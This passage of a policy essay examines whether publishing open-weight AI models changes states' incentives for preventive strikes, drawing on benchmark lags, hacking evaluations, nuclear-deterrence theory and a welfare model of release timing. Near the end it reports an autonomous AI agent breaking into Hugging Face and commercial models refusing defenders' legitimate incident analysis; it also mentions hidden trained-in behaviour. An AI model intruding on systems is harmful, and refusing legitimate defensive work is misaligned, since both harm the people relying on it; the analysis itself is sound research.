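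A government that becomes stronger or more aggressive cannot take back weights that are already public. A rival can also verify this commitment without inspectors, by downloading the model and running it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that ordinary arms control suits AI badly, because civilian and military uses look so similar that verification would require access to states' military and economic secrets. With open weights, the rival would still find it harder to rule out hidden behaviour that the developer had trained into the model than to confirm the release, so its armed forces might hesitate to depend on it.

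Publishing can also reveal something about a government's intentions if an aggressive government would lose more by it than a peaceful one. Suppose a peaceful government would lose 5 in revenue by releasing its best model, while an aggressive one would lose 50 because it would give up its chance of domination. If avoiding an attack is worth 20 to either, only the peaceful government will publish, so a rival can tell which kind it faces. But if each has a much better model in reserve and would lose only 1 by releasing an old one, both will publish and the rival will learn nothing about their intentions.

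Most releases are also weak signals because companies make them to win customers. A company that publishes for profit reveals nothing about its government's intentions, and that government may also buy a stronger, closed model from another company. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon has given AI contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research on how Chinese military experts reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from DeepMind, Google's British-based laboratory. The experts consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. People who think this way might see a generous release as official policy, but they would be just as likely to assume that the state controls whatever the company has not released.

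Publishing a model's weights ends the publisher's monopoly on that model, but if the publisher has a stronger model in reserve, a monopoly on the next one is still possible. If publication gave the trailing state everything it needed to keep up, the publisher's motives would not matter, and the state would be reassured even by a company that cared only about market share.

A release could even add to the fear. In the example above, suppose the published model is so impressive that the trailing government raises its estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 40 to 60 percent. To keep the expected loss at 10, the release would then have to lower the chance that only the rival gets that advantage from 50 to about 33 percent. If the government concludes that the publisher must have something better in reserve, that chance may stay at 50 percent, in which case the expected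 loss rises to 15.

Unequal computing power also makes open release less reassuring. If two states have the same weights but one has ten times as many chips to run them, that state can put ten times as many copies to work on weapons, hacking or AI research. If the model is good at AI research, the better-supplied state may soon have a superior model that it does not publish. Equal access to the weights would then only briefly stop the trailing state from falling further behind. The release would be more reassuring if the model's main military uses needed only a few copies, or if the trailing state had enough chips to defend itself.

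The trailing state also has to judge whether future models will be published, and a promise to publish them is no more credible than any other promise. A developer that has published every model so far may intend to publish the next one, but the more powerful that model is, the more the developer and its government would gain by withholding it (the power-shift problem). New managers or a new administration could also reverse the policy (the type-shift problem). A long record of releases is good evidence that a developer will keep publishing ordinary commercial models, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer would publish the first model that seems capable of deciding a war.

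Even a developer that keeps its promise to release a model's weights will have the finished model to itself during testing, perhaps for a few weeks. That head start could matter a great deal if the model could improve itself quickly, though it would hardly matter if AI progress were gradual. A trailing government that expected rapid self-improvement would want to strike before training ended. The developer could reduce its head start by publishing partly trained versions along the way, but these would also show a potential attacker how close it was to finishing.

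A state that relies on a rival's published models may neglect its own. If the releases then stop, it falls behind at once and has to guess why they stopped. The publisher may only want to protect its revenue or keep a dangerous model from criminals, but the halt would look like the start of a bid for dominance to a government that already fears one.

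## How much of a lead does open release remove?

The best open-weight models of 2026 can do roughly what the best closed models did two to eight months earlier, depending on the skill and who tests it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in its July report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, though AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has few such networks. AISI had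 measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

A lag of this kind measures how long ago closed models had the abilities that open models have now, but not how much more the newest closed models can do. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and after that a lag of a few months meant a large gap in ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in a part of the Chrome browser, the best American models ran code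 of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that it was released within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an independent estimate is close to theirs. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) place GLM-5.3 just below GPT-5.5 and six to seven months behind the closed frontier, though they warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese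 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Estimates of the lead in general ability vary more, partly because testers measure it differently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. CAISI (2026) looks for the American model whose results are closest to those of the model being tested. Its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open model, included two benchmarks with questions that developers could not have trained on. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, an advocate of open models, compares models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a commercial index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it.

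| Source | Date | What it compares with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open models, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
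| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

An estimate of the lead depends on the day someone makes it. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 29 days further behind in the 29 days after its release because no better open model came out. The estimate also depends on the benchmarks used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure every model with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. An old benchmark can be too easy to tell the newest models apart, and a new one can be too hard to separate the older ones.

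The estimates do not show a clear trend either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking fell over a similar period.

### The gap between countries

Most of these comparisons set a Chinese open model against an American closed one, but they don't measure how far China trails the United States, because Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, and American companies publish some of theirs. Amazon, for example, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was the best American open model and was about six months behind the closed frontier, roughly three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

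Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) recounts that American officials and AI companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In July, however, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one set of coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. His conclusion is too strong given the hacking tests that AISI and CAISI published a week after the launch, because a country can catch up in writing software and still be well behind in breaking into it.

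The effect of a release on the incentive to strike has to be considered separately for the American lead over China and for the lead both countries hold over the rest of the world. Moonshot narrowed the first by building Kimi K3 and the second by publishing it. When a Chinese company publishes a model, China gains little because its government could presumably have used the model anyway, and the United States gains little because it has better models. The main beneficiaries are the countries that could not have built such a model.

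Ergo does not shift the balance between the two powers much either, because China already has a better model. An American release would shift it only if the model were better than anything in China. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best public closed model, scores 368. If Anthropic had published Fable 5.2's weights when it released the model in November, China would have gained an improvement that took American developers about ten weeks. Chinese developers might have needed longer to make it themselves, and the gap in hacking ability was wider. Even so, releasing the strongest public model's weights would have removed a lead of only months.

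### What it takes to run a published model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Flanders-China. If they are compressed to half a byte each, as is common, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes, so one copy needs a server with at least eight 192-gigabyte chips. A ministry, a university or a criminal gang with some money could rent one. GLM-5.3 is considerably smaller, with 700 billion parameters according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, but 320 billion according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

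Running an open model can cost less than paying for a closed one. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

Even with the same model, countries differ in how many copies they can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, with the remaining 18 percent spread across all other countries. If the United States and China ran the same model on all their chips, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. Neither would do that, because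 most of those chips serve paying customers, but the ratio gives an idea of how unequally the two countries could use the same model.

### What developers and armies keep

Developers use their models before they release them. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores on his index earlier with private models, so a lag measured from public release is too short. Suppose a company uses a new model for two months before selling access to it, and an equally good open model appears four months after that. The company has then had a six-month lead over everyone else. Some models stay restricted for longer. Fasano and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software.

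Mozilla found that none of sixteen prominent open releases came with full information about the training data. The missing information hampers some recipients' work on the next model more than others'. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says all of the improvement came from further training, according to eWeek. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had a similar starting point, but only a team with the right methods and enough chips could have turned it into something like GLM-5.3 by August.

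An army that has the model and the chips may still fail to use them. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and few navies have mastered them. Britain built the first carriers, but its navy saw them mainly as support for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to use them as a striking force. Suicide bombing needs little money but a big change in how a group operates. Horowitz finds that older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it.

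Applied to AI, Horowitz's theory implies that publishing weights removes much of the financial barrier but leaves the organisational one in place. An army still has to connect the model to its own data, test it on classified networks, retrain its staff and decide what the model may do without human approval. The leading state may not be best at this, because a large military that has succeeded with its existing methods may change more slowly than a smaller one that feels threatened. A release could therefore help an ambitious regional power's military more than either superpower's.

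Organisation matters less when a model can do the whole job. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without human input. Whoever receives such a model needs a server and a target, but very little doctrine or training.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A four-month lag leaves a larger gap in capability if AI improves faster. Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of pace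 is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

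According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle has doubled about every 5.5 months, and open models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time halved for both and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, closed models could handle tasks three times as long as open models could. If it halved only for closed models, they could handle tasks eight times as long after a year, but the lag would have grown only to about eight months. A government that tracked only the lag would therefore miss most of the growth in the difference in task length.

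Open developers may be able to keep up, because they can also use AI in their research, including each other's published models. By Mozilla's count, open models had been improving faster than closed ones, doubling every 3.9 months. Raschka also finds no sign so far that closed developers are pulling away, since Kimi K3 came out 95 days behind the frontier in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind in November. But closed developers have better models to help with their research and can use them before anyone else, and those in the United States have far more chips for experiments. If AI assistance becomes the main source of progress, these advantages will reinforce one another, and publishing older models will do little to offset them.

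### How abilities spread without a release

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model on them. This can work very well. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its model R1, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error.

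But distillation mainly passes on what the answers demonstrate. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first judged these models nearly as good as ChatGPT, but the training had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the answers barely covered. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. American developers restrict their models' help with hacking, so Kimi K3 may have seen few good examples if it learned from those models' answers. Or Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking than Z.ai did.

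GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation alone. Few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had trouble collecting its answers in bulk, yet GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's performance within months. Z.ai could have distilled GPT-5.5, which was more widely available, but it credits its own training methods. No estimate separates the months Chinese developers saved through distillation from those they gained through their own work. Distillation by itself also cannot put a developer ahead of the one whose model it copies.

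Theft could remove more of a lead than open release does. A spy who copied a closed developer's weights would get its current model, perhaps before release. A government that had the stolen weights would have strong reasons to keep that secret, and measurements of public models would not show the theft's effect on the lead.

American companies keep their best models closed, so open release is probably not the main way AI reaches China from the United States. China's progress comes mostly from its own developers, with an unknown amount of help from distillation and theft. Open release matters much more for countries that cannot train a frontier model. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight models, so if one company stopped publishing, the spread would be delayed only slightly. If all Chinese companies stopped, the best open model in December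 2026 would be Ergo, and everyone who relies on open models would be about three months further behind.

### The size of the power shift

These limits suggest that a release changes the balance of power by much less than the difference between having frontier AI and not having it. In an invented example, a leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a war if it alone has frontier AI, and a 50 percent chance if its rival has equally good models, as many chips and the same skill in using them. A download gives the rival only an older model. If that closes a third of the 30-point gap, the leader's chance of winning falls to 70 percent.

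The leader then loses 10 points from the release instead of 30. That loss is smaller than the combined cost of war in the earlier examples, so the leader would not fight to prevent it, however likely the release was. But the rival is still 20 points behind and has almost as much reason as before to worry about the leader's next model. A release therefore provokes the leader less and reassures the rival less when chips, secret models and research methods keep the leader ahead.

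The shift would be larger if the leader's newest model got out, if a few copies were enough to do serious damage, or if the rival had no good models of its own. If two small states had similar armies and neither could train a frontier model, a downloaded model might matter a great deal to whichever used it first. The releases of 2026 matter less for the United States and China, because each already has models about as good as, or better than, those the other publishes.

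The tests measure whether a model can write software, solve mathematical problems or break into a network, not how useful it would be in a war. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its results about abilities other than hacking. There is also no reason to expect military value to rise smoothly with benchmark scores. A slightly better model may make no difference to a war until it can do something the older one could not, such as running its own code on an enemy's computers. Governments therefore have to guess what a four-month lag is worth. One might think that losing the lead would leave it 5 points worse off in a war and another might think 40, and in the earlier examples only the second would consider fighting to keep it.

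## Does wider access create new reasons to strike?

An open release most helps those who could not have built a comparable model themselves, including hospitals and small firms but also weaker states, criminals and terrorists. What these groups do with the model could bring states into conflict even if the United States and China were content with the balance between them. Political scientists have long debated a similar question about nuclear weapons, whether war becomes more or less likely as more states get them.

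### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) gives the best-known argument that war becomes less likely as more states acquire nuclear weapons. A state can dissuade an attacker through defence, by making an attack hard to carry out, or through deterrence, by making the response too painful to risk. Waltz argues that nuclear weapons deter well because states can judge the danger without much calculation. In a conventional war, both sides may expect to win, and even the loser can expect to survive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that the Americans would tire and accept a compromise. Nuclear states mainly have to consider how many cities they would lose, and a few warheads are enough to make that prospect frightening. Waltz suggests that a minor power could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals assume that it has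 more.

Waltz accepted that a state might be tempted to strike a rival's nuclear programme before it succeeded, but thought such strikes were rarely worthwhile. Early in the programme, the target cannot hit back with nuclear weapons, but it can rebuild unless the attacker keeps striking or occupies the country. Later, the attacker cannot be sure the target doesn't already have a bomb. Israel had just destroyed Iraq's reactor when Waltz was writing, and he thought the raid had made Arab states more determined to get nuclear weapons.

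Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a later book also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, doubts that states behave so rationally, because large organisations with their own habits and interests control the weapons. Military officers tend to favour preventive war. They often believe that war is inevitable, they prefer to attack on their own terms, and they leave postwar problems to politicians. American generals kept recommending preventive war against the Soviet Union after civilian leaders had rejected it. In 1954 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the National Security Council that the military could guarantee success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had plenty of bombs. President Eisenhower had no moral objection, but he asked a group of officers, "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?"

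Sagan worries about countries where civilians have less control over the armed forces than in the United States. In 1965, for example, Pakistan's military-controlled government went to war with India to take Kashmir before India finished a military build-up. Sagan does not claim that the United States nearly attacked.

Nuclear states have so far avoided the wars that Sagan fears, but there have been few such states. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair to Waltz, because Sagan has to be right only once.

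### Would a downloaded model deter anyone?

Neither scholar was writing about AI, and Waltz's main premise does not apply well to it. Downloading a model does not give a government the power to destroy a city. The model may help the government attack computer networks, but its enemies cannot tell how much damage it could do, and it cannot prove its ability without showing them what to repair. Its enemies can also download the same model and look for the same weaknesses. A threat this uncertain resembles the conventional threats that, in Waltz's account, fail to stop leaders from gambling.

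AI models also become obsolete in a way that missiles do not. Waltz, following the strategist Bernard Brodie, argues that a weapon that does not have to fight others of its kind remains useful when a better one appears. An old missile can still destroy a city, but a year-old hacking model may achieve little against a network defended by newer models.

Waltz also expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly, which he thought fortunate because rapid changes can be unsettling. He expected the least stable governments not to pursue them, since such governments rarely sustain an expensive programme that takes many years to produce results. By contrast, anyone with a suitable computer can download open model weights in hours.

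His argument that preventive strikes are futile carries over much better. If bombing a reactor achieves little because the target can rebuild it, bombing a country for downloading a model achieves even less, because the country can download another copy. Sagan's argument about officers also carries over, since it concerns the people who recommend an attack and not the weapon they fear. It may apply less to sabotage by intelligence agencies, whose habits Sagan does not discuss.

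Open release therefore spreads some of the power to do harm but little of the fear of retaliation that Waltz relied on. This alone does not make war likely, but it might lead to attacks between states in four ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

### Regional rivals

When great powers compete, the weapons they develop also reach weaker states and can cause wars between them. Bas and Coe think this is especially likely when local rivals have seen what a weapon did elsewhere and one of them is much more likely to get it first, as Israel was before the Six-Day War.

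Published weights reach both rivals at once, but one may be able to use the model militarily long before the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has an even chance of winning a war today and that war would do each side damage worth a tenth of what is at stake. If the faster adopter's chance would rise to 80 percent and stay there for years, the slower one would lose 30 points, more than the combined damage of 20 points, and might attack first. If the faster adopter's chance would rise only to 60 percent, the slower one would do better to accept the shift.

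Bas and Coe warn that even negotiating an arms package can provoke an attack, because the other side then expects the balance of power to shift. Once capable models are freely available, a deal to import chips for a large data centre might have the same effect. But Bas and Coe also expect a state that depends on a foreign supplier to fight early if it thinks supplies are about to stop. A country that runs published weights on its own chips has less reason to fear a cutoff than one that rents access to a closed American model, so in this case openness removes a reason to fight.

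The slower rival's attack would be preventive. The evidence that AI could cause such an attack comes from older weapons and is not strong. Bas and Coe acknowledge that statistical studies of conventional arms transfers have produced mixed results.

A regional war can also draw in great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that research on AI and war has neglected this danger. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, and note that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. They estimate the risk by multiplying the number of smaller conflicts by the chances that great powers join on opposite sides, that the fighting then escalates, and that nobody calms it down.

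The risk of a great-power war depends heavily on how often diplomats calm escalating crises. Suppose there are ten new conflicts a year, great powers take opposite sides in 20 percent of them, and 5 percent of those start to escalate. If diplomats calm 90 percent of the escalating crises, one great-power war results every hundred years on average. If AI leaves leaders less time to decide, or floods them with false information, and diplomats calm only 80 percent, the rate doubles. These numbers are invented, and Kempkey and colleagues give none. They judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy wars and alliances will increase the risk, but stress that they are assessing the direction of the change, not its size. All their judgements assume that weaker states and armed groups get capable AI, through open release or otherwise. A great power that entered a proxy war would usually be defending a client,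 so its attack need not be preventive.

### Attacks blamed on the wrong state

In February 1998, two 16-year-olds in California, guided by an Israeli teenager, broke into unclassified systems that the American armed forces used to manage and deploy troops. The United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq at the time, and investigators traced some of the traffic to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reports that the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. Investigators took more than three weeks to identify the teenagers.

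The case, known as Solar Sunrise, is the best evidence that a government can suspect a state of an attack carried out by private individuals at an especially dangerous moment. Hamre said that after about a week officials were convinced the intruders were probably hackers, though they could not be sure, according to *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, an article from the American military news service DVIDS. The case is also evidence of caution, since the United States did not attack Iraq over the intrusions. But a military briefing published by the National Security Archive noted that the attention such incidents attract increases the pressure for a quick response.

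Researchers disagree about whether AI will make attackers harder to identify. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that identification may become harder if many attackers use similar AI, if AI makes it easier to plant false evidence, or if human operators leave fewer traces. But investigators could still examine servers, motives and intercepted messages, and AI could help them do so faster. If each attacker had a different version of a model, the peculiarities of each version might also help identify who used it. An open release removes that clue if everyone uses the same published model without altering it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) lists sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons as attacks that could be very hard to trace to their source.

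When only a few states can carry out sophisticated attacks, sophistication is evidence that a state was responsible. Wider access weakens that evidence. Suppose that in a typical crisis a country suffers five serious intrusions, four by its rival and one by somebody else. If a release raises the number by others to six, the rival is responsible for only four in ten. A government that understands this has more reason to wait for proof. One that still assumes only states have such skill will blame its rival for all ten and be wrong about six, compared with one before the release. The danger of blaming the wrong party is therefore greatest soon after a release, before intelligence agencies have adjusted. Even after they adjust, the rival can hide its own attacks among everyone else's.

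A strike in response to such an incident would be retaliatory. If leaders mistook the intrusion for the start of a larger attack, as American officials briefly feared in 1998, the strike would be preemptive. It would be preventive only if a government used the incident as an excuse. Waltz imagined something like this with a nuclear-armed Libya, where the victim of an anonymous attack might claim to have identified Libya as the culprit and seize the chance to silence it. He expected this risk to make weak nuclear states careful, but a government's own care cannot protect its country if private individuals there are using a model that anyone can download.

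### Strikes on the hosts of dangerous users

A government that knows who is attacking it may still have to decide how to respond to the country the attackers operate from. States have used force in such cases. In 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. Many people have since doubted the evidence for those links. In 2019, during an exchange of fire with armed groups in Gaza, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. It said it had already stopped their attack.

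Neither case involved AI, and in both the target could do little to retaliate. A nuclear-armed state that hosted dangerous users would be much safer from attack. Most governments would also first ask the host to arrest the users or the cloud company to cut them off. A strike becomes more likely if the host refuses or has lost control of the area, but it might still achieve little. Users who lost one data centre could rent servers in another country, and those with a small enough model could run it at home. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* points out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, and raises the question of whether AI companies and scientists would be legal targets if their work supported a war.

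Downloading a model also gives a violent group only part of what it needs. Kempkey and colleagues stress that people learn practical skills in conflict zones that open AI models cannot teach, such as how to use equipment under fire and evade countermeasures. They cite Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and note that, so far, human skill has spread rather than knowledge about AI. They still think AI-assisted planning will probably increase the number of attempted terrorist attacks and the share that succeed.

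Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) expects governments to do little about open models before the first serious incident, then to panic and ban them. It considers this tolerable because it expects the first AI-assisted attacks to be only slightly worse than today's attacks, though it admits that AI might improve too fast for a smaller attack to serve as a warning first. A ban would not remove copies abroad, so a frightened government might then consider acting against countries that still allowed open models.

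A strike against users of an open model is retaliatory if they have already attacked and preemptive if their attack is imminent. It is preventive if a government bombs a data centre because a group there might become dangerous in a few years, even though the government fears the group's power rather than the host country's.

### Bargains with more parties

Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more peaceful than one with several, because each of the two knows whom to watch and can estimate the other's strength. With more powers, alliances shift and threats are harder to identify. Two states form only one pair that might need an agreement, but five states form ten pairs and ten states form 45. If open release gives more states a useful military capability, more of these pairs will have something new to bargain over and monitor.

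Bas and Coe explain why such bargains are difficult even between two states. A state that expects to gain from a new technology could compensate its rival, for instance with territory, but would have to do so in advance, because afterwards the rival could no longer force it to. If the expected shift is large, adequate compensation might be so great that it threatened the survival of the state providing it. A third state that could attack whichever side had weakened itself would make this harder still.

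AI may also advise the negotiators. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. Those models are now very old, and real leaders can ignore their advisers. But if many governments relied on the same free model, they might share its faults.

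There is little direct evidence that wider access to AI has spoiled any bargain between states. The argument that it could is weakest for agreements about frontier models, because downloading a model does not give a country the means to build the next one. The United States and China could therefore still negotiate over new models without involving dozens of other countries. An agreement to keep existing abilities from spreading would need many more participants. If a bargain failed because one side expected to lose power, the resulting attack would be preventive. Poor monitoring could also lead to a preemptive attack if a state mistook a military exercise for preparations for war.

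### Who gains from a release?

All four dangers depend on how much a release adds to what people could have obtained anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this mathematically. If a laboratory withholds a powerful model, other people eventually get an adequate substitute by building, stealing or distilling one, or by downloading a competitor's. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and well-funded criminals, do so at a rate of λS per year, and defenders at a rate of λD. The average wait in years is 1 divided by the rate.

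In the baseline case, Commey assumes, for illustration, that adversaries obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70. At a rate of λ, the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which gives 61 percent after one year for adversaries and 50 percent for defenders.

To value access over time, Commey counts each year of it but gives later years less weight, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35. The discounted years of access that a group gets while the laboratory withholds its model are

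λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This grows with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. The table applies the formulas to the baseline rates.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having one after a year of restriction | 61% | 50% |
| Increase in that chance from immediate release | 39 points | 50 points |
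| Discounted years of access under restriction | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Discounted years of access after immediate release | 2.86 | 2.86 |

In this example, restriction delays both groups but delays defenders more. Release therefore adds more to the defenders' access, and to their expected capability if the model is equally useful to both groups. If the model were about 28 percent more useful to adversaries, release would add equally to both groups' expected capability after a year. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' access as to the defenders'.

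For Commey, whether release is better depends on more than whether adversaries are faster. That comparison leaves out opportunistic attackers, who would not steal or build a model but would use a free one. Restriction gives them almost no access, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release. Nobody can recall the weights if they prove more harmful than expected, and defenders may be slow to use them. When Commey adds these effects and the wider benefits of access, the best policy in the baseline case is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it 1.72 years later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, well ahead of permanent restriction, and release with minimal restrictions is last.

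The ranking depends on the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, and permanent restriction was best in 18 percent of them. That share fell to 8 percent with a narrower range of values and rose to 32 percent with a wider one. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, because nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how quickly adversaries and defenders find substitutes.

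The model measures welfare and does not directly address war. A release could improve welfare by helping millions of defenders and still cause the one incident that leads to a strike. But Commey's distinction between groups helps in thinking about strikes. A major state that already has a comparable AI model gains almost nothing from a release, so the release gives its rivals little new reason to attack it. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, and a government might blame their attacks on another state or use force against a host country to stop them. Weak states also gain a lot if they could not soon have found a substitute, which matters for regional rivalries.

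### The defenders' case

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need the same tools as attackers, and that criminals will get capable models regardless of the law. In July 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed a letter supporting open models, according to Astral Codex Ten. Commey adds that many independent defenders can do work that one laboratory cannot, because they know different software, languages and local conditions.

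An incident that month gives the argument some support. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. Commey reports that the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The staff then used the open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, without sending sensitive evidence to another company. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own closed models, an unreleased research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Commey cautions that one cannot tell from a single case how often closed models obstruct defenders, or whether another tool would have done as well.

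If wide access does strengthen protection, it should weaken several reasons to strike. Fewer successful intrusions would mean fewer chances to blame the wrong state and less cause to attack a host country. A government that trusted its networks would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack and strike first. Waltz thought the world would be tranquil if defences were so strong that nobody would attack them. Published models may contribute more to this kind of dissuasion than to the deterrence he expected from nuclear weapons.

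But a model protects people only once they use it to fix something. Defenders have to find a flaw, test a repair and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that they have missed. In Commey's simulations, publishing at once beats giving defenders a head start only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries do. Many defenders will not, because running a large model takes expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which a large bank can afford but a small hospital cannot. Biological defence is slower still, because vaccines and protective equipment have to be manufactured, however good a model's advice is. Wide access is therefore most likely to reduce the risk of strikes where defenders can repair their systems within days, and least likely where protection takes months and an attack needs only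 a few capable people.

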